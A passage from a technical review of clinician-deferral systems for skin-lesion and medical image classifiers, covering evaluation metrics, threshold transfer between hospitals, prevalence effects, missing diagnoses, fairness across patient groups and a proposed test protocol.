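For a classifier with 80% accuracy and q = 0.80, this is 0.032 + 0.020 = 0.052. Averaged over all thresholds, about 5% of images would be silent failures, compared with 10% if confidence were random.

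But AUGRC ignores the clinician's mistakes. If the clinician never made any, every system error would be a silent failure, and AURSAC over the full range would equal 1 − AUGRC. In practice, a system can lower its AUGRC by deferring lesions that the dermatologist will misdiagnose. Standard AUGRC also averages over every deferral rate, although Traub and colleagues suggest a partial version for applications where some rates are irrelevant. One can also weight missed melanomas more heavily instead of counting all errors equally.

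For a particular clinic, results at a fixed workload are more informative than any area under a curve. Suppose the clinic has enough staff to review 20% of lesions, and its system defers 200 of 1,000, including 70 of the 110 melanomas. The dermatologist recognises 56 of those 70, and the classifier recognises 28 of the 40 that the system keeps. Melanoma sensitivity is 84/110, or 76%. The dermatologist misses 14 melanomas, and the classifier misses 12 that no dermatologist sees. Reporting the two kinds of miss separately helps the clinic decide whether to improve the dermatologist's reading or the system's deferral.

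A deferral rule should also beat a rule that ignores confidence. On brain MRI, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues looked for the largest share of slices that each model could decide alone with at most 20% errors. For Gemma-4-12B, the best confidence threshold accepted 48% of slices, but accepting every "yes" answer covered 52%. For MedGemma-4B, no threshold kept errors within that limit, while accepting every "yes" covered 35%.

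### Taking a threshold to another hospital

Suppose a system defers the least confident 20% of images at its home hospital. If its confidence scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. At a new hospital, the scores have the same spread, but their mean is half a standard deviation lower. The same threshold is now only 0.34 standard deviations below the new mean, so the system defers 37% of images.

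That is about 166 extra referrals per 1,000 images. At two minutes each, they take a dermatologist five and a half hours. If the mean falls by a full standard deviation, the deferral rate reaches 56% and the extra work takes 12 hours. The new hospital could lower the threshold until the rate returned to 20%, but it would then accept automatic answers at confidence levels the home hospital chose to refer.

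Suppose the classifier's confidence stays the same at the new hospital while its errors double from 100 to 200 per 1,000 images. The dermatologist is right on 75% of deferred images at both hospitals. The result depends on how many of the new errors are on deferred images, so the table shows two cases.

| Per 1,000 images | Home hospital | Errors double at every confidence level | Extra errors spread evenly over all images |
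|---|---|---|---|
| Images deferred | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Classifier errors on deferred images | 60 | 120 | 80 |
| Classifier errors never deferred | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Dermatologist's errors | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System errors | 90 | 130 | 170 |
| Errors avoided by deferral | 10 | 70 | 30 |

The number of unchecked errors doubles or triples, while the deferral rate and the dermatologist's accuracy stay the same. In the last row, deferral avoids more errors at the new hospital because the classifier is much worse there. A paper that reported only this improvement over the classifier would therefore be misleading, since the system would look better at the hospital where it is more dangerous.

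A diagnostic threshold chosen on one dataset can miss nearly all the malignant lesions in another. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on HAM10000 to separate malignant from benign lesions and chose its threshold on the original data. They then tested it on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of photographs from Stanford's clinics. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.65, so the classifier still ranked lesions somewhat better than chance, but sensitivity at the original threshold fell from 68% to 4%. The version of DDI they used contained 98 malignant lesions, and the classifier labeled about 94 of them benign.

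Staff usually took the DDI photographs with a smartphone from about six inches away, whereas HAM10000 consists of dermatoscope images. DDI also includes diseases that HAM10000 lacks, so the test can't show which difference hurt performance. It does show that AUC, which is measured across all thresholds, can hide almost total failure at the one a clinic would use.

### When melanoma becomes rarer

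As with the brain MRI models earlier, positive answers become less reliable when a disease is rarer. For melanoma, suppose sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%. Write π for the share of lesions that are melanomas. The positive predictive value, the share of "melanoma" answers that are right, is

PPV = 0.80 · π / (0.80 · π + 0.10 · (1 − π))

The negative predictive value, or NPV, is the share of "not melanoma" answers that are right.

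| Per 1,000 lesions | 11% melanoma | 2% melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 88 | 16 |
| Melanomas missed | 22 | 4 |
| False alarms | 89 | 98 |
| PPV | 50% | 14% |
| NPV | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 88.9% | 89.8% |

Accuracy barely changes, but the share of "melanoma" answers that are correct falls from half to one in seven. If every lesion labelled melanoma goes to a dermatologist, the dermatologist at the second clinic reads 114 lesions to confirm at most 16 melanomas.

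NPV can be high at a low-risk clinic even when the system misses many melanomas. If sensitivity at the second clinic were only 50%, the system would miss ten of the 20 melanomas, but its NPV would still be 98.9%. Calling every lesion benign would give an NPV of 98%. A report from a low-risk clinic therefore needs to state sensitivity, even when NPV is high.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in a general clinic as at a referral centre. They might not be, since melanomas in a general clinic may be smaller or at an earlier stage.

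### Answers and diagnoses that nobody recorded

Once a system is in use, the clinic gets the dermatologist's opinion only on deferred lesions. It can't tell whether the dermatologist would have caught the classifier's mistakes on the other lesions, so it can't work out the effect of deferring more. Testing the system on old records avoids this problem if clinicians read every image at the time, as radiologists did in the mammography studies.

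The clinic can fill part of this gap by sending the dermatologist a random sample of the lesions that the system would keep, as suggested earlier. Suppose the system keeps 8,000 lesions a year, and the clinic checks a random 5% of them and finds four errors among the 400. Each checked lesion represents 20, so the estimate is 80 errors a year. Because the estimate is based on only four errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 22 to 205.

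The true diagnosis may be missing too. Daneshjou and colleagues point out that doctors don't regularly biopsy benign lesions, which can make a system that misses many melanomas look sensitive. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, and a system finds 30 of them with 100 false alarms. Doctors biopsy all 130 flagged lesions and a random tenth of the other 870. Those 87 biopsies find about two of the 20 missed melanomas. If only biopsied lesions are counted, sensitivity appears to be 30/32, or 94%, when it is really 60%, and specificity appears to be 46% when it is really 89%.

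Because the tenth was chosen at random, the clinic can correct the estimate by counting each of those 87 lesions ten times. In practice, doctors biopsy lesions that look suspicious to them, so simple reweighting fails. Following patients for several years, or checking a cancer registry, would find some of the missed melanomas.

DDI includes only lesions that doctors biopsied, so that every lesion has a diagnosis. Doctors had already found these lesions worrying enough to remove or sample, so the benign ones are harder to classify than those in a typical clinic, and accuracy on DDI is probably lower than it would be on all the lesions that patients bring in.

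### Estimating what deferral changed

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) evaluates deferral like a medical treatment. For each image, it compares the result if the classifier decides with the result if the clinician decides. Only one of these happens, so the other result has to be obtained another way.

Scoring is simpler when the classifier can also run on the deferred images, even though its answers there are not used. The effect of deferral on those images is the clinician's accuracy minus the classifier's. Multiplying this difference by the deferral rate gives the system's gain in accuracy over the classifier alone. On a chest X-ray task, deferring 20% of images raised accuracy on those images by 21 percentage points, or about four points over all images. The 21-point gain measures how well the system chose which images to defer,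 and the four-point gain measures the benefit to the whole clinic.

When the classifier's answers on deferred images are unavailable, for instance because a company won't release them to an auditor, Palomba and colleagues compare images just on either side of the deferral threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of the lesions just below the threshold, which it keeps, and the dermatologist is right on 85% of those just above it, which are deferred. Lesions this close to the threshold should be nearly alike, so deferring them raises accuracy by an estimated five percentage points.

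This rests on several assumptions:

- The classifier's accuracy and the dermatologist's accuracy must each change smoothly around the threshold. Data can contradict this assumption but can't prove it.
- Deferring one patient must not affect the result for another. Fatigue would break this assumption, as would a batch made up of one kind of lesion.
- The analyst needs each image's deferral score, or at least the order of the scores.
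- The true diagnosis must be available on both sides of the threshold.

The last condition is hard to meet for skin lesions. If deferral leads to more biopsies, doctors discover the dermatologist's errors more often than the classifier's. In the example, suppose half of the classifier's errors are melanomas that it called benign and that nobody biopsied. The records would then show the classifier as right on 90% of lesions, and deferral would appear to lower accuracy by five points when it actually raises accuracy by five.

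The estimate also applies only at the threshold. A clinic can use it to decide whether to defer slightly more or fewer lesions, but not to count confident errors far from the threshold, where a new camera or an unfamiliar disease could do the most harm. In the tests on real data, most of these estimates were not statistically significant, partly because too few images were near the threshold.

### Results for each group of patients

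A system can help patients on average while doing little for some of them. On the same chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral raised accuracy on men's deferred images by as much as 26 percentage points, while the gains for women were smaller and not statistically significant. They conclude that deferral benefits men but not women. That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant gain may still be real, and showing that the groups differ requires testing the difference between them.

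The evidence on skin tone concerns classifiers rather than deferral. The first version of DDI had 208 photographs of light skin and 207 of dark skin, and Daneshjou and colleagues matched the lesions by diagnosis where they could. The HAM10000 classifier had an AUC of 0.72 on light skin and 0.57 on dark skin. Another classifier, DeepDerm, detected 69% of malignant lesions on light skin and 23% on dark skin. Because the lesions were matched, differences in disease shouldn't explain much of these gaps. If a clinic had discharged everyone whose lesion DeepDerm classified as benign, it would have missed about 15 of 49 cancers on light skin and 37 of 48 on dark skin.

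Other studies find smaller gaps. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found that AUC was 0.07 lower on average for darker skin. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019) found no trend in accuracy with skin tone in the ISIC 2018 training images. However, those images include few people with dark skin, and the study estimated skin tone from the photographs with an imperfect formula.

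In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) argue that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. They trained a network on HAM10000 and ISIC 2019, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier to its internal features on each new data set. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 on familiar skin cancers and other growths to 0.21 on a collection made up mainly of conditions such as eczema and infections. On DDI, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.14. This network did worst on the lightest group, but another did worst on the darkest.

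The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first two figures come from tasks with eight and seven categories and the third from a task with two. The gap is also hard to interpret because each group had only 55 to 77 test images. If about a quarter of the images were malignant and the true balanced accuracy was 0.65 in every group, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.12 between the best and worst of the three groups.

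These results are also consistent with the large gaps that Daneshjou and colleagues found. Kunwor and colleagues fitted the final classifier on DDI images, including images of dark skin, before testing it on other DDI images. The published version of the DDI study, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), reports that further training on DDI closes the gap between light and dark skin. A clinic that installs a classifier without local training may therefore see a much larger gap than Kunwor and colleagues did.

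In the same study, dermatologists also did worse on images of dark skin and uncommon diseases. Deferring more images of dark skin to them may therefore help less than a clinic expects. A test needs to report the clinician's accuracy on deferred images for each group, as well as the classifier's.

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairHAI, a benchmark for fairness in systems that share decisions with clinicians. It also proposes PecMan, which trains a separate classifier for each group of patients. Another network then selects which of the classifiers to use and whether to add a clinician's answer. PecMan needs each patient's group only during training. It had the best scores on all four of FairHAI's image sets, with an area of 97.6% on HAM10000 against 91.6% for an ordinary learning-to-defer method.

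These scores are weak evidence about fairness in a skin clinic. On HAM10000 the groups are men and women, so the benchmark doesn't test fairness across skin tones. The simulated clinician is right on 98% of images for both sexes and makes errors at random, so sending every image to the clinician would remove almost any gap between the groups. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this simulated clinician is a simplification. The scores are also areas under a curve that spans every possible workload, and PecMan's include combined answers as well as deferred ones.

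The benchmark also appears to label basal cell carcinoma, a cancer, as benign, so a system could lose marks for recognising it. The benchmark counts 1,438 of 9,948 HAM10000 images as malignant. The full dataset has 1,440 images of melanoma, actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease, and 1,627 of melanoma or basal cell carcinoma. The benchmark leaves out only 67 images, too few to explain the difference between 1,627 and 1,438.

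### A test protocol

No study described so far tests a deferral system on skin-lesion images from new hospitals using real dermatologists' answers. Such a test could run as follows.

1. Split the data by patient, so that nobody appears in both training and testing. With HAM10000, the closest substitute is to split by lesion.

2. Hold out whole hospitals. No image from them should influence the classifier, the rejector or the threshold. The test hospitals should differ in ways that matter in practice, such as their cameras, patients' skin tones and melanoma rates.

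3. Choose the threshold on separate patients at the home hospital, then freeze it. Report the deferral rate it produces at each new hospital, along with melanoma sensitivity, false alarms and the melanomas that no clinician saw. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues recommend validating the threshold on each population that a system will serve. A second analysis can therefore set a new threshold on some of the new hospital's patients and test it on the rest, which shows how much local adjustment helps.

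4. Use recorded answers from clinicians like those who will receive the cases. They should read every test image without seeing the classifier's answer, so that the researchers can calculate results at any deferral rate. A smaller trial should then tell them which cases the system deferred, since that message can change their decisions. Biopsies or long follow-up should supply the diagnoses, including for a random sample of lesions that everyone considered benign.

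5. Report confidence intervals for every hospital and group. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, advises choosing the subgroups in advance and reporting their uncertainty. With 100 melanomas and a sensitivity of 80%, the interval extends about eight percentage points either way, and a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas would need 5,000 lesions to supply them. To allow for patients with several lesions, researchers can calculate the intervals by repeatedly resampling patients instead of images. They should also state how they measured skin tone. The usual Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin responds to ultraviolet light, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that researchers have questioned its use for testing fairness.

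6. Monitor the deferral rate after installation. If a system normally defers 20% of 1,000 images a week, chance alone will rarely take the rate below 16% or above 24%. A rise to 37%, as in the earlier example, would stand out in the first week. If the classifier's errors double while its confidence stays the same, the deferral rate won't change, so the clinic also needs to check a random sample of kept images. With 40 checks a week, it would find about 20 errors in ten weeks at the home hospital's error rate, and 40 if that rate had doubled.
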